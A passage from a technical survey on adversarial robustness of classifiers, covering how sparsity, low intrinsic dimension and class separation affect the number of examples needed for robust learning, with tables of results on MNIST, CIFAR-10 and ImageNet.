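The two Gaussian classes with d = 10,000 and noise 5 show how large the difference can be. Inputs have a length of about 510, and the best classifier with weights of length 1 gives a typical score of 100, or 50 after an attack with ε = 0.5. With these scores as margins, the complexity term of the bound falls to 1% only after about 1 million examples without the attack and 4.6 million with it. In fact, one example is enough without the attack, and about ten are enough with the attack. If d grows and the noise stays at half the fourth root of d, the ratio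 of the two bounds remains close to 4 but the true ratio grows like √d, up to a logarithmic factor, so comparing the bounds would miss the gap.

Calculating the error of specific learners gives better evidence for the value of sparsity. In one case of the Gaussian model of Dan and colleagues, the class means are +6 and −6 in one coordinate and zero in all others, d = 10,000, and the learner doesn't know which coordinate is informative. A classifier that uses only the informative coordinate has a robust error of about 3 in 10 million at ε = 1. The table shows roughly how many examples two learners need.

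| Learner | 1% standard error | 1% robust error at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the average of every coordinate as its weight | 50 | 250,000 |
| Uses only the coordinate with the largest average | 2 | 2 |

The first learner puts a small random weight on each of the 9,999 useless coordinates. The absolute values of these weights sum to about 8,000/√n, and the attack multiplies that sum by ε. With 100,000 coordinates, this learner needs about 500 examples for standard error and 25 million for robust error, while two examples are still enough for the second learner.

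Adversarial training can find the sparse classifier even if we don't know in advance that only one coordinate matters. Suppose it maximizes the average score under attack among all weights of Euclidean length 1. The solution gives no weight to coordinates whose average is smaller than ε in absolute value, and shrinks the other averages toward zero by ε before using them as weights. After nine examples, only about 27 of the useless coordinates have averages above 1 in absolute value, most of them barely, and the robust error is about 4 in a million.

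Sparsity thus removes the gap on this distribution, provided the learner makes use of it.

Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, also avoid the objection by calculating the robust error itself. They derive exact formulas for adversarially trained linear classifiers with different penalties, in the limit where n and d grow in a fixed ratio. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels follow a linear rule, possibly with noise. Penalizing the dual of the attack norm, which for sup-norm attacks is the sum of the weights' absolute values, can substantially reduce robust error. The choice of penalty matters more as the attack radius grows, especially when data are scarce. The formulas describe particular training methods, so they don't show how many samples the best possible learner needs.

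### Adversarial training in sparse regression

In regression, the usual loss is the squared error. For a linear prediction x·β of a value y, the largest squared error that a sup-norm attack can cause is

(|y − x·β| + ε‖β‖₁)².

In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) point out that adversarial training under sup-norm attack is similar to the Lasso, a standard method that adds a multiple of ‖β‖₁ to the squared error and sets many coefficients to zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the two methods gave almost the same coefficients over the whole range of penalties.

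Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the error of the adversarially trained prediction, apart from noise, is at most of order √(log d / n). Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, improve this to

s·log d / n

when only s of the d true coefficients are nonzero and the inputs satisfy a standard condition that rules out near-redundancy among small groups of variables. No method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. With s = 10, increasing d from 10,000 to a million raises this error by only half.

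Both results bound ordinary error, measured at the training inputs, and require a training radius that shrinks in proportion to √(log d / n) as the dataset grows. For d = 10,000 and inputs of typical size 1, the radius that Xie and Huo use is roughly 0.5 with 1,000 examples and 0.2 with 9,000. The results therefore show that sup-norm training benefits from sparsity, but they don't establish how many examples it takes to withstand a fixed attack, under which small errors in many coefficients could still add up.

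A follow-up, *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (Xie and Huo, 2025), analyzes when adversarial training makes irrelevant coefficients exactly zero, with the number of variables held fixed. It guarantees this with positive probability only if the radius shrinks like 1/√n. This result also concerns ordinary estimation.

One result of Ribeiro and colleagues does bound robust error relative to ordinary error. When there are more coefficients than examples, many choices of β can fit the training data exactly, and sup-norm training with a small enough radius gives the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, ‖β‖₁. The square root of its robust error exceeds the square root of its ordinary error by at most ε‖β‖₁. If the learner instead chooses the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean length, the corresponding bound grows with √d. Neither bound limits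 the ordinary error.

### Sparse weights in neural networks

Yin and colleagues also prove a lower bound for neural networks. It covers all networks for which the product of the layers' spectral norms is at most r, where a layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. If L is the root-mean-square length of the training inputs, the complexity under attack is at least a constant times

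r·(L + ε√d)/√n.

They contrast this with an ordinary bound that contains only the logarithm of d. But that bound also assumes limits on a second norm of the weights, so the two results apply to different families of networks. For dense images, L also grows like √d, as it does for linear classifiers.

For networks with one hidden layer, they show that limiting b₁, the sum of the absolute values of the first layer's weights, removes √d from the attack term. The term becomes 2εb₁b₂/(γ√n), where b₂ measures the size of the second layer and γ is the margin. The ordinary part still contains a logarithm of d.

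This theorem's bound on robust error is loose for two reasons. It counts a training image as a failure whenever a computable upper limit on the damage from an attack is too high, even if no attack succeeds. Its constants are also very large. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, the ordinary part of the bound is at least about 40 for any margin the network can typically reach, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Awasthi and colleagues later bounded the complexity of such networks under attack directly, without the upper limit on damage.

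Yin and colleagues trained a four-layer network on the full MNIST training set with the penalty on absolute weights. As with linear classifiers, a stronger penalty reduced the difference between test and training error under attack.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) used this theory in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* to explain differences between 20 network architectures. They trained all of them on CIFAR-10 against sup-norm attacks with ε = 8/255, then tested them against attacks in three norms. In the table, an image counts towards the last column only if the network withstands every attack on it.

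| Architecture | No attack | Sup-norm attack | Euclidean attack | 1-norm attack | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 (transformer) | 76.0% | 38.2% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| CoAtNet (hybrid) | 77.7% | 39.9% | 33.8% | 42.3% | 32.2% |
| ViT (transformer) | 78.8% | 38.0% | 30.9% | 39.3% | 29.2% |
| WideResNet (convolutional) | 89.5% | 44.1% | 22.6% | 23.7% | 20.9% |
| ResNet (convolutional) | 87.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 15.9% | 14.3% |

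PVTv2 and CoAtNet had the sparsest weights and the highest accuracy in the last column, while ResNet and its variants had much denser weights. Liu and colleagues conclude that sparse weights contribute significantly to transformers' better robustness.

The sup-norm results don't support this explanation. In theory, sparse weights help against sup-norm attacks, yet ResNet did better against them than PVTv2. The transformers' largest advantage was against attacks that keep the sum of the absolute changes within ε. Such an attack lowers a linear classifier's score by ε times the classifier's largest weight, so concentrating the weights on a few coordinates should make the classifier less robust to it.

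Changing the sparsity directly had a small effect. Penalizing the absolute values of ResNet's weights raised its accuracy under all attacks by about two percentage points but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images. The gain was much smaller than the 19-point difference between ResNet and PVTv2. Replacing convolution with attention in three of CoAtNet's four stages raised its accuracy under all attacks from 27.6% to 30.3%, but replacing it in only one stage lowered accuracy to 26.7%.

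The measure of sparsity is also rough. It is the share of weights anywhere in the network that are smaller than 1% of the largest weight, so a network can score high and still use every pixel. On CIFAR-10 this share was 65% for ViT and 15% for ResNet. On ImageNet it was 95% for ViT and 92% for ResNet, and their accuracies under all attacks were 24.8% and 20.1%.

Sparse models were also more robust in more recent tests, but these didn't measure how many training examples robustness takes. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) compares two ways of reducing an input to a few features before a small network classifies it. Ordinary principal component analysis generally uses all coordinates for each feature, while the sparse version uses only some. The network withstood attacks better with the sparse features, and its accuracy without an attack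 was similar. This is close to the linear theory, because sparsity in the first step directly limits how far a sup-norm attack can move each feature.

*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) removes 80% of a network's weights to improve its performance on unfamiliar image styles. The pruned network withstood gradient attacks better than an ordinarily trained dense network at nearly every attack strength. The two networks were also trained differently, so sparsity may not be the only cause.

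Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study the gradient instead of the weights, meaning how strongly a network's output responds to each pixel of a given image. For two-layer networks, they analyse a method closely related to sup-norm adversarial training as the numbers of examples and neurons grow and ε slowly shrinks. In this limit, the method selects, from the classifiers with the lowest ordinary loss, one that minimizes the average sum of the gradient's absolute values plus a measure of complexity. A linear classifier's gradient is its weight vector, so this again favours weights whose absolute values have a small sum. In their experiments, adversarial training lowered the sum of the gradients' absolute values and made the gradients sparser.

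Sparse gradients are a weaker property than sparse weights in a linear classifier. A network can respond to only a few pixels in each image and still depend on nearly all pixels overall, because those few pixels differ between images. The calculations for linear classifiers assume that the same few coordinates matter for every input.

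## Data near a low-dimensional surface

Data can vary in only a few ways even when every coordinate matters. Photographs of a statue under a lamp of changing brightness may differ in nearly every pixel, but the lamp's brightness alone determines the whole image. If each pixel value is proportional to the brightness, the images lie on a line in the space of all possible images. Their intrinsic dimension k, the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally, is 1, while the ambient dimension d is the number of pixel values. A learner can exploit a low intrinsic dimension even when no small set of coordinates contains the useful information.

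### Projecting onto a subspace

Suppose all inputs lie in a k-dimensional linear subspace, such as a plane through the origin in ordinary space. A learner that knows the subspace can replace each input with the nearest point in it before classifying. This projection does not move clean inputs, and it removes the part of an attack perpendicular to the subspace. For example, if the data lie on the first axis and an adversary moves (2, 0, 0) to (1.7, 0.3, −0.2), projection gives (1.7, 0, 0). This reduces the Euclidean length of the change from 0.47 to 0.3.

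After projection onto the subspace, a Euclidean attack of radius ε is equivalent to an attack of radius ε in k dimensions, because projection never lengthens a change and the adversary can still make any change of length up to ε within the subspace. The lowest possible robust error and the number of examples needed are therefore the same as for the k-dimensional problem. A learner that doesn't know the subspace can determine it from k unlabeled inputs in general position.

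For fixed k, neither the standard nor the robust sample count grows with d, so the gap between them stays bounded, though it can still be very large. If we place Prach and Lampert's 23-coordinate counterexample in a subspace of a million-dimensional space, ordinary learning needs at most a few dozen examples, while 99% robust accuracy takes 16.4 million.

Bounds that grow with d improve in the same way. In the simplified calculation for smooth label probabilities, projecting two-dimensional data from a ten-dimensional space down to two dimensions reduces the number of examples needed for an excess standard error of 5% from 64 million to 400.

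Peng and Yang point out, however, that methods that fit noisy values exactly can be less vulnerable in higher dimensions, where training points are farther apart. With 10,000 examples, the attack radius at which these methods become vulnerable rises from 0.01 in two dimensions to about 0.4 in ten.

### Sup-norm attacks within the subspace

Projection is less effective against sup-norm attacks. An attack that changes every coordinate by ε has a Euclidean length of ε√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, this length is about 1.7 at the usual radius of ε = 8/255. If the adversary chose the sign of each change at random, projecting onto a 20-dimensional subspace would reduce the length to about 0.14. But the adversary can choose the signs to match a direction within the subspace.

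Low dimension alone doesn't make a sup-norm attack small. The attack can move a point by ε‖u‖₁ along a unit vector u. For a typical direction in d dimensions, ‖u‖₁ is about √(2d/π), which is 44 for d = 3,072. Even if the subspace is a single line in such a direction, the attack can shift a point along it by about 1.4, or 80% of the attack's full Euclidean length.

The importance of this shift depends on its size relative to the distances between data points, which may also grow with d. For example, if we double the width and height of every image by copying each pixel into a block of four, the intrinsic dimension stays the same, d quadruples, and all Euclidean distances double. Averaging each block turns a sup-norm attack of radius ε on the large image into one of radius ε on the original, so robust classification against sup-norm attacks is exactly as hard as before. The same averaging turns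 a Euclidean attack of radius ε into one of radius ε/2.

Orthogonal projection isn't always the best first step against sup-norm attacks. Suppose the data lie on the line through the origin and (1, 2), and the label depends on the side of the origin. The weights (0.2, 0.4) point along the line and give the input (t, 2t) a score of t. For positive t, they withstand attacks of up to 1.67t, because their absolute values sum to 0.6. The weights (0, 0.5) don't point along the line, but they give the same scores on unaltered inputs and withstand attacks of up to 2t because they are sparse.

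If a robust classifier exists within the subspace, the number of examples needed still grows with the subspace's dimension, k. Hanneke and Shaeiri's guarantee holds for every set of permitted changes, so it covers a sup-norm attack after projection onto the subspace. Linear classifiers that first project onto a known 20-dimensional subspace have a VC dimension of 21. If one of them is perfectly robust, 126,000 examples are enough to guarantee an average robust error of at most 1%. The same formula gives 18.4 million examples for linear classifiers on all 3,072 coordinates.

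Some earlier bounds depended on the ambient dimension even for families of classifiers with a small VC dimension. They applied to a relaxed task, in which the learner only has to do as well as classifiers that withstand a slightly larger attack radius. The best contained the product of the VC dimension and the ambient dimension. Montasser points out that the new bound removes the ambient dimension factor.

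### When the signal grows with the ambient dimension

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, analysed how the attack and the signal grow together. In their model, a hidden vector z of k numbers has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate and mean μ for one class and −μ for the other. The learner sees only x = φ(Wz), where the matrix W turns the k numbers into d numbers and the increasing function φ transforms each of those separately.

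Their main theorem is about the classifier with the lowest standard error. Let σ be the smallest factor by which W stretches a vector. As d grows, the difference between this classifier's robust and standard errors goes to zero if

- ε/σ goes to zero, for Euclidean attacks, or
- ε√d/σ goes to zero, for sup-norm attacks.

The reason is easiest to see without φ, when the classifier in effect recovers z from x and checks which side of a plane z lies on. Changing x by a Euclidean distance L moves the recovered z by at most L/σ. L is at most ε for a Euclidean attack and ε√d for a sup-norm attack.

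Suppose the noise in every coordinate of x has standard deviation 1 and W stretches all directions equally. Then σ is √(d/k), so a Euclidean attack moves z by at most ε√(k/d) and a sup-norm attack by at most ε√k. The table gives the robust error of the most accurate classifier when the classes are equally common and μ has length 1. Without an attack, this classifier's error is 15.9% in every row. The last column assumes the signal lies along a typical direction.

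| k | d | Euclidean attack, ε = 1 | Sup-norm attack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 50% | 65% |
| 30 | 300 | 24.7% | 28.7% |
| 3 | 300 | 18.4% | 19.4% |
| 300 | 30,000 | 18.4% | 65% |
| 30 | 30,000 | 16.6% | 28.7% |
| 3 | 30,000 | 16.1% | 19.4% |

Under Euclidean attacks, the conflict between standard and robust accuracy fades as d grows relative to k. Under sup-norm attacks, increasing d makes no difference, and the conflict fades only if ε√k becomes small.

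In simulations of Euclidean attacks with ambient dimension d = 300 and intrinsic dimension k between 1 and 300, Javanmard and Mehrabi found that the gap between robust and standard error shrank as d/k grew. They also fitted mixtures of low-dimensional Gaussians to MNIST and computed the most accurate classifier for these mixtures exactly. The gap between its robust and standard errors also shrank as d/k grew. The MNIST experiments used images generated from the fitted model, so they don't show that the same is true of the original digits.

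Other classifiers for the same data can stay vulnerable. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier uses only the sign of the first coordinate of x. An attack can always shift this coordinate by ε, so the gap between the classifier's errors with and without an attack doesn't vanish, whatever k and d are. This example isn't very worrying, because when k is large, one coordinate reveals little about the label, so the classifier is barely better than chance even without an attack.

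### Curved surfaces and network size

Without low-dimensional structure, the size of a robust network can grow exponentially with d, as Li and colleagues showed with their grid version of the faint-coordinate example. If the classes are a distance s apart, the network may need at least on the order of (1/s)^((d−1)/6) weights. With s = 0.1 and d = 3,072, this is about 10^512 weights. The bound holds however small the attack radius is compared with s. It also extends to other kinds of models whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters.

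If the data lie on a sufficiently regular k-dimensional surface and the classes are r-separated in the sup norm, a network with roughly

(√d / (r − ε))^(C·k·log d)

weights is enough, where C is a constant. Li and colleagues summarise this as exponential in k, although the ambient dimension also appears in both the base and the exponent. For fixed k, the bound grows faster than any power of d but much more slowly than an exponential in d.

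They also prove a lower bound that grows exponentially with k. It is informative only when the sup-norm distance between the classes is less than about √(k/d), which is 0.08 for k = 20 and d = 3,072.

The upper bound assumes that attacked inputs stay on the surface. To extend it to other attacks, the learner can first replace each attacked input with the nearest point on the surface. The original input is on the surface and within ε of the attacked one, so the nearest point is also within ε of the attacked one and therefore within 2ε of the original. With this step, a classifier that withstands changes of size 2ε along the surface withstands all changes of size ε. However, the classes must then be more than 4ε apart, and the network must be large enough to find the nearest point.

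These results concern the number of network weights, not the number of training examples. A task can require a huge network but no examples if the learner already knows all the labels and the network only has to store them. In Li and colleagues' construction, the labels that survive an attack are arbitrary, so a learner that doesn't know them also needs exponentially many examples. The argument is the same as in Prach and Lampert's counterexample.

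An upper limit on network size implies an upper limit on the number of examples needed. The VC dimension of these networks is at most polynomial in the number of weights, and the bounds of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri on the number of examples are proportional to the VC dimension. On a k-dimensional surface, the number of examples needed for robustness to attacks along the surface is therefore at most exponential in k, apart from the same logarithms of d.

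Exponential growth in k also occurs without attacks. In *Blessing of Dimensionality for Approximating Sobolev Classes on Manifolds*, Tan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) study how well a family of functions can approximate every function with values and slopes within fixed limits on a k-dimensional surface. If the family has complexity n, measured by a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions, the worst-case error is at least of order n^(−1/k), up to a logarithmic factor. The constant depends on the surface's own geometry, not on the space around it. At k = 20, halving this lower bound requires increasing n by a factor of about a million.

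### Concentration in a small volume

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) ask what must be true of the data for a robust classifier to exist. They scale the inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1 and consider Euclidean attacks of size up to ε. If a classifier has a robust error of at most δ, then at least one class has a fraction 1 − δ of its inputs in a very small set. For inputs with d dimensions, the volume of this set is at most e^(−dε) times the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

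This is because an input withstands the attack only if it lies at least ε from the boundary of its region, and in high dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is close to the boundary. With d = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, less than 5 parts in 100 trillion of the volume is far enough inside.

Small volume is a much weaker condition than low dimension. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.99 has full dimension but only about 4 parts in 100 trillion of the volume of a ball of radius 1. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that data with a robust classifier lie near a low-dimensional surface.

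Small volume also isn't sufficient for robustness, because two classes can occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class concentrates on its own set and few of its inputs lie within 2ε of another class's set. Their condition is a version of r-separation that allows exceptions, and like r-separation, it doesn't limit the number of examples needed to find a robust classifier.

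They also give a practical method for data in which each class has its own low-dimensional subspace. The method expresses each input as a combination of training points and certifies a region around the input, bounded by flat faces, in which the prediction can't change. On MNIST, this method and randomized smoothing, a standard method based on adding noise to inputs, each certified some changes that the other could not.

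### Directions that the data leave free

When data lie near a k-dimensional surface in d-dimensional space, a learning algorithm that uses this structure needs few training samples to find a robust classifier. An algorithm that ignores it gets no information from the training data about the other d − k directions, and an adversary can move inputs along any of them.

For a k-dimensional surface in d-dimensional space, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call d − k the codimension. To withstand every attack of radius ε on every point of the surface, a classifier must be correct at all points within ε of the surface. These points form a tube that has d dimensions, even though the surface has only k.

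For example, suppose the surface is a 10-by-10 flat square and ε is 1. About 50 balls of radius 1 around training points cover the square. But in 3,072 dimensions, these balls cover only about 0.1% of the tube, and covering all of it takes at least 48,900 balls. In general, the number of balls needed to cover the tube around a flat k-dimensional surface in d dimensions grows at least like (d − k)^(k/2).

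A learner that is only guaranteed to be correct in balls around its training points needs more examples as d grows. Nearest neighbours avoids this problem under Euclidean attacks. If both classes lie in the same flat subspace, moving an input at right angles to that subspace adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training point. The nearest training point stays the same, so the method classifies the input as if it had been projected onto the subspace, without being given the subspace.

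The calculation with balls is a worst case because it allows the classifier to give arbitrary answers outside them. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) proposes letting each adversarial example come from anywhere in the region closer to its training point than to any other training point, instead of from a fixed ball.

A network trained by gradient descent doesn't give arbitrary answers outside the balls, but training can leave its weights unchanged in the free directions. Gradient descent changes the first-layer weights of a fully connected network only by adding multiples of the training inputs. If these inputs all lie in a subspace, the component of the weights perpendicular to it keeps its random initial value, however many examples there are.

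A linear classifier shows how weights that training never changes can make a model vulnerable. Suppose each input is +1 or −1 in the first of 3,072 coordinates and zero in all others, and training raises the first weight to 3. The other 3,071 weights start as random numbers with standard deviation 1/√3,072 and never change. They have no effect on unaltered inputs, but their absolute values sum to about 44. A sup-norm attack with ε = 0.1 therefore lowers the score from 3 to about −1.7 and succeeds on every input. If the untrained weights were zero, the classifier would withstand any attack with ε below 1.

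*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a similar result for two-layer networks under Euclidean attacks. If a constant fraction of the directions are off the subspace and a constant fraction of the neurons are active, the gradient's component off the subspace doesn't shrink as the input dimension d grows. A change much shorter than the input can then flip the network's answer on an input of length about √d where its margin is smallest. The same direction works for every input, but the length needed varies.

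The proof that the network's answer flips requires far more directions perpendicular to the data surface than neurons. For a surface of dimension k = 20 in an input space of dimension d = 3,072, it covers only networks with at most eight neurons. Melamed and colleagues attribute this restriction to their proof technique, and deeper networks showed the same vulnerability in their experiments.

As a simple remedy, they suggest either starting from smaller random weights or adding a penalty on the squared weights, which shrinks the unused part of the weights a little at every step. The penalty can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a typical penalty of 0.0005, it takes about 87,000 steps to shrink the unused part by the factor of 78 that their theory suggests for d = 3,072.

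Melamed and colleagues reduced MNIST to 32 principal components and trained three-layer networks on the result. Smaller initial weights in the first layer increased the distance to adversarial examples in general and to those off the subspace. They had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace, where the training data do constrain the network.

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) object that this vulnerability disappears if training continues long enough, because the trained weights keep growing until the fixed ones are negligible in comparison. They propose another explanation, in which the data consist of clusters, each with a small random offset away from the subspace. The network learns to use these offsets, which are small in each coordinate but add up across many coordinates.

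In this model, the network classifies typical unaltered inputs correctly, but the size of the sup-norm attack needed to fool it shrinks to zero as d − k grows. Like the faint last coordinate in Prach and Lampert's example, the offsets help identify the label, but a small attack can erase them. The theorem assumes that √k·ln k is much smaller than k. At k = 20, √k·ln k is about 13, so the theorem probably doesn't apply to data with such a low intrinsic dimension.

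Adversarial training can remove the part of the weights off the subspace even if the learner doesn't know the subspace. For a linear classifier, deleting this part leaves every training score unchanged and shortens the weight vector, which reduces the damage from a Euclidean attack and therefore the loss. Javanmard and Mehrabi use this to prove that, under the same condition on W, the difference between robust and standard error also vanishes for adversarially trained linear classifiers. They don't bound the number of examples needed to make either error small. The argument also doesn't apply to training against sup-norm attacks, because deleting the part off the subspace can increase the sum of the weights' absolute values, as in the example with the line through (1, 2).

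In practice, training leaves image networks unconstrained in many directions. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes decision boundaries that stay close to the surface of natural images and bend slightly around the training examples, so a short step off the surface can cross the boundary.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) altered images of random noise until a CIFAR-10 network assigned each one to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They measured the dimension of the resulting set with the participation ratio, which counts the directions in which a set varies, giving less weight to those with little variation. The set's dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a class.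 The network was 94.8% accurate on unaltered images and 0% under attack. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, but even the most robust networks' sets usually had a far higher dimension than real images did.

A participation ratio of 3,060 doesn't mean that each class fills nearly all of image space, because even a scattering of isolated points could have the same ratio. The noise images already vary in every direction, so the altered ones will too if the changes are small. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave a lower bound of about 500 on the dimension.

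Salvatore and colleagues also calculate how far a random point is from an ellipsoid in the same space. The average squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one of full dimension. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the Euclidean length of the usual sup-norm attack on CIFAR-10. The dimension of these sets therefore can't by itself explain why such small attacks succeed.

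## Separation, intrinsic dimension and sparsity measured on image datasets

The theorems take the separation r and the intrinsic dimension k as given, but for photographs both must be estimated from a finite set of images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the separation of four datasets and found that the classes in all of them are much farther apart than the usual attacks can move an image.

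### Distances between differently labelled images

For every training image, they found the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance in the sup norm. They then found the closest training image with a different label for every test image. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from part of ImageNet, grouped into nine classes), with pixel values from 0 to 1.

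| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Average distance, training to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.479 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.264 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.492 |

Classes are r-separated if they are at least 2r apart. The CIFAR-10 training images are r-separated for r = 0.106, which is more than three times the attack radius ε. SVHN has the smallest ratio of r to ε, about 1.5.

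These figures leave out a few images. From SVHN's 73,257 examples, Yang and colleagues removed two copies of one picture, labelled 1 and 5, and a very noisy picture with a wrong label. In Restricted ImageNet they found three pictures that each appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, and two more noisy pictures. With the duplicates left in, the smallest distance between classes is zero and no classifier can get both copies right, even without an attack. But they lower the best possible training accuracy by only about 0.001 percentage points.

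A sup-norm distance of 0.212 is easy to reach, because only one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values has to differ by 54 of the 255 levels, and unrelated photographs nearly always differ by that much somewhere. Yang and colleagues checked how much the labels matter by reassigning them at random. On MNIST, the smallest distance fell from 0.737 to 0.231, so the digit classes are further apart than arbitrary groups of digits. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.212 to 0.125, and the average hardly changed (0.479 to 0.476). Even with random labels, the CIFAR-10 training set is r-separated at twice the attack radius, although nobody could learn such labels.

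Separation also depends on how the images are represented. The adversarial pruning experiments reduced each MNIST image of a 1 or a 7 to 25 numbers. Separating the two classes at r = 0.3 then required removing 1,879 of 13,007 examples. In the original pixels, no two digits of different classes are that close. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but some of the distance in pixel space evidently comes from detail lost in the reduction to 25 numbers.

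### A robust classifier for separated classes

Yang and colleagues prove that any r-separated distribution has a classifier with perfect standard accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at radius r. The classifier picks the class that can produce the point nearest to the input.

With r = 0.106 and ε = 0.031, an unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.212 from every other class. The attack can change each distance by at most 0.031. The altered image is therefore at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from the others, so its own class is still the nearest and the answer stays the same.

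The classifier is also locally smooth. Let each class's score be its distance divided by r. Moving the input a distance d then changes each score by at most d/r. The correct class's score starts at least 2 below the others, so it is still the lowest after any move shorter than r.

This classifier resembles nearest neighbours, but it needs the distance to every possible member of each class, not just to the training examples. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how many examples a learner needs. In Prach and Lampert's counterexample, the classes are as far apart as the data allow, and robust learning still takes exponentially many examples.

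Separation among the measured images also doesn't guarantee separation across the distribution, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 2ε of a training image from another class, so we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of fresh images lie that close to any of the existing 50,000 training images from another class. Two fresh images from different classes could still be closer together, and the smallest distance between classes can shrink but not grow as images are added. Yang and colleagues reply that such pairs must be rare, since they don't show up in the test sets. That seems right for accuracy on those test sets, which is mainly what Yang and colleagues want to explain.

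### Are training methods to blame?

Since a robust and accurate classifier should exist, Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results of trained networks to the training methods. They reject an earlier argument that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict. That argument used overlapping Gaussian features and an attack at least as large as the distance between the class means in each coordinate. Neither condition fits these image datasets.

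One study trained networks on data that included the test images, to show that ordinary architectures can represent a robust classifier. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network withstood attacks on 99.99% of the test images. This shows that the network is large enough to fit those images, but a network that had memorised them would score just as well.

They then compared training methods without this unfair advantage. TRADES adds a penalty on how much an attack can change the network's output. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. All the figures in the table below are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

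| Training | Test accuracy, no attack | Test accuracy under attack | Training accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 93.5% |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 48.6% | 91.2% |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 52.3% | 78.8% |

The methods that made networks robust also made them much smoother around the test images, as the theorem suggests. But these networks performed far better on training images than on test images. Yang and colleagues conclude that robust training generalizes badly and that techniques such as dropout can help.

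The method matters, since robust test accuracy rose by almost nine percentage points with the same training images. However, fewer than four points of dropout's 16-point reduction in the gap between training and test accuracy, shown in the table, came from higher test accuracy, and the rest came from lower training accuracy. With plain adversarial training, dropout didn't improve robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

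We would also expect a shortage of data to produce a network that is robust on its training images but not on new ones. A learner facing Prach and Lampert's distribution would show this pattern even with the best possible training method. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations, and some evidence supports a shortage of data. Salvatore and colleagues note that the leading CIFAR-10 defences train on additional images generated by diffusion models, which they read as a practical sign that robustness needs more samples.

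### Estimating dimension from neighbours

The most common estimates of intrinsic dimension use distances between neighbouring images. If data fill a k-dimensional surface evenly, the number of points within a distance t of an image grows in proportion to t^k. If the image's nearest and second-nearest neighbours are at distances r₁ and r₂, the nearest is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂, so the chance that r₂/r₁ exceeds any μ ≥ 1 is μ^(−k). Half of the ratios should therefore be below 2^(1/k), which is 1.41 for k = 2 and 1.029 for k = 24.

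The two-neighbour method turns this into an estimate:

1. For each of N images, find the distances r₁ and r₂ to its two nearest neighbours and compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁.
2. Sort the ratios from smallest to largest. About a share i/N of them are no larger than the i-th, μᵢ.
3. For every i below N, plot −log(1 − i/N) against log μᵢ. In theory the points lie on a line through the origin with slope k.
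4. Fit such a line and take its slope as the estimate.

The maximum-likelihood method uses more neighbours. With m neighbours at distances T₁ to T_m, it averages log(T_m/T_j) over the nearest m − 1 and takes the inverse of that average. For distances of 1.00, 1.03 and 1.05, the two logarithms are 0.049 and 0.019, and the estimated dimension is about 29. To get one number for a whole dataset, we average the logarithms over all images before taking the inverse.

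Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this method to seven datasets.

| Dataset | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CelebA (faces) | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
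| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

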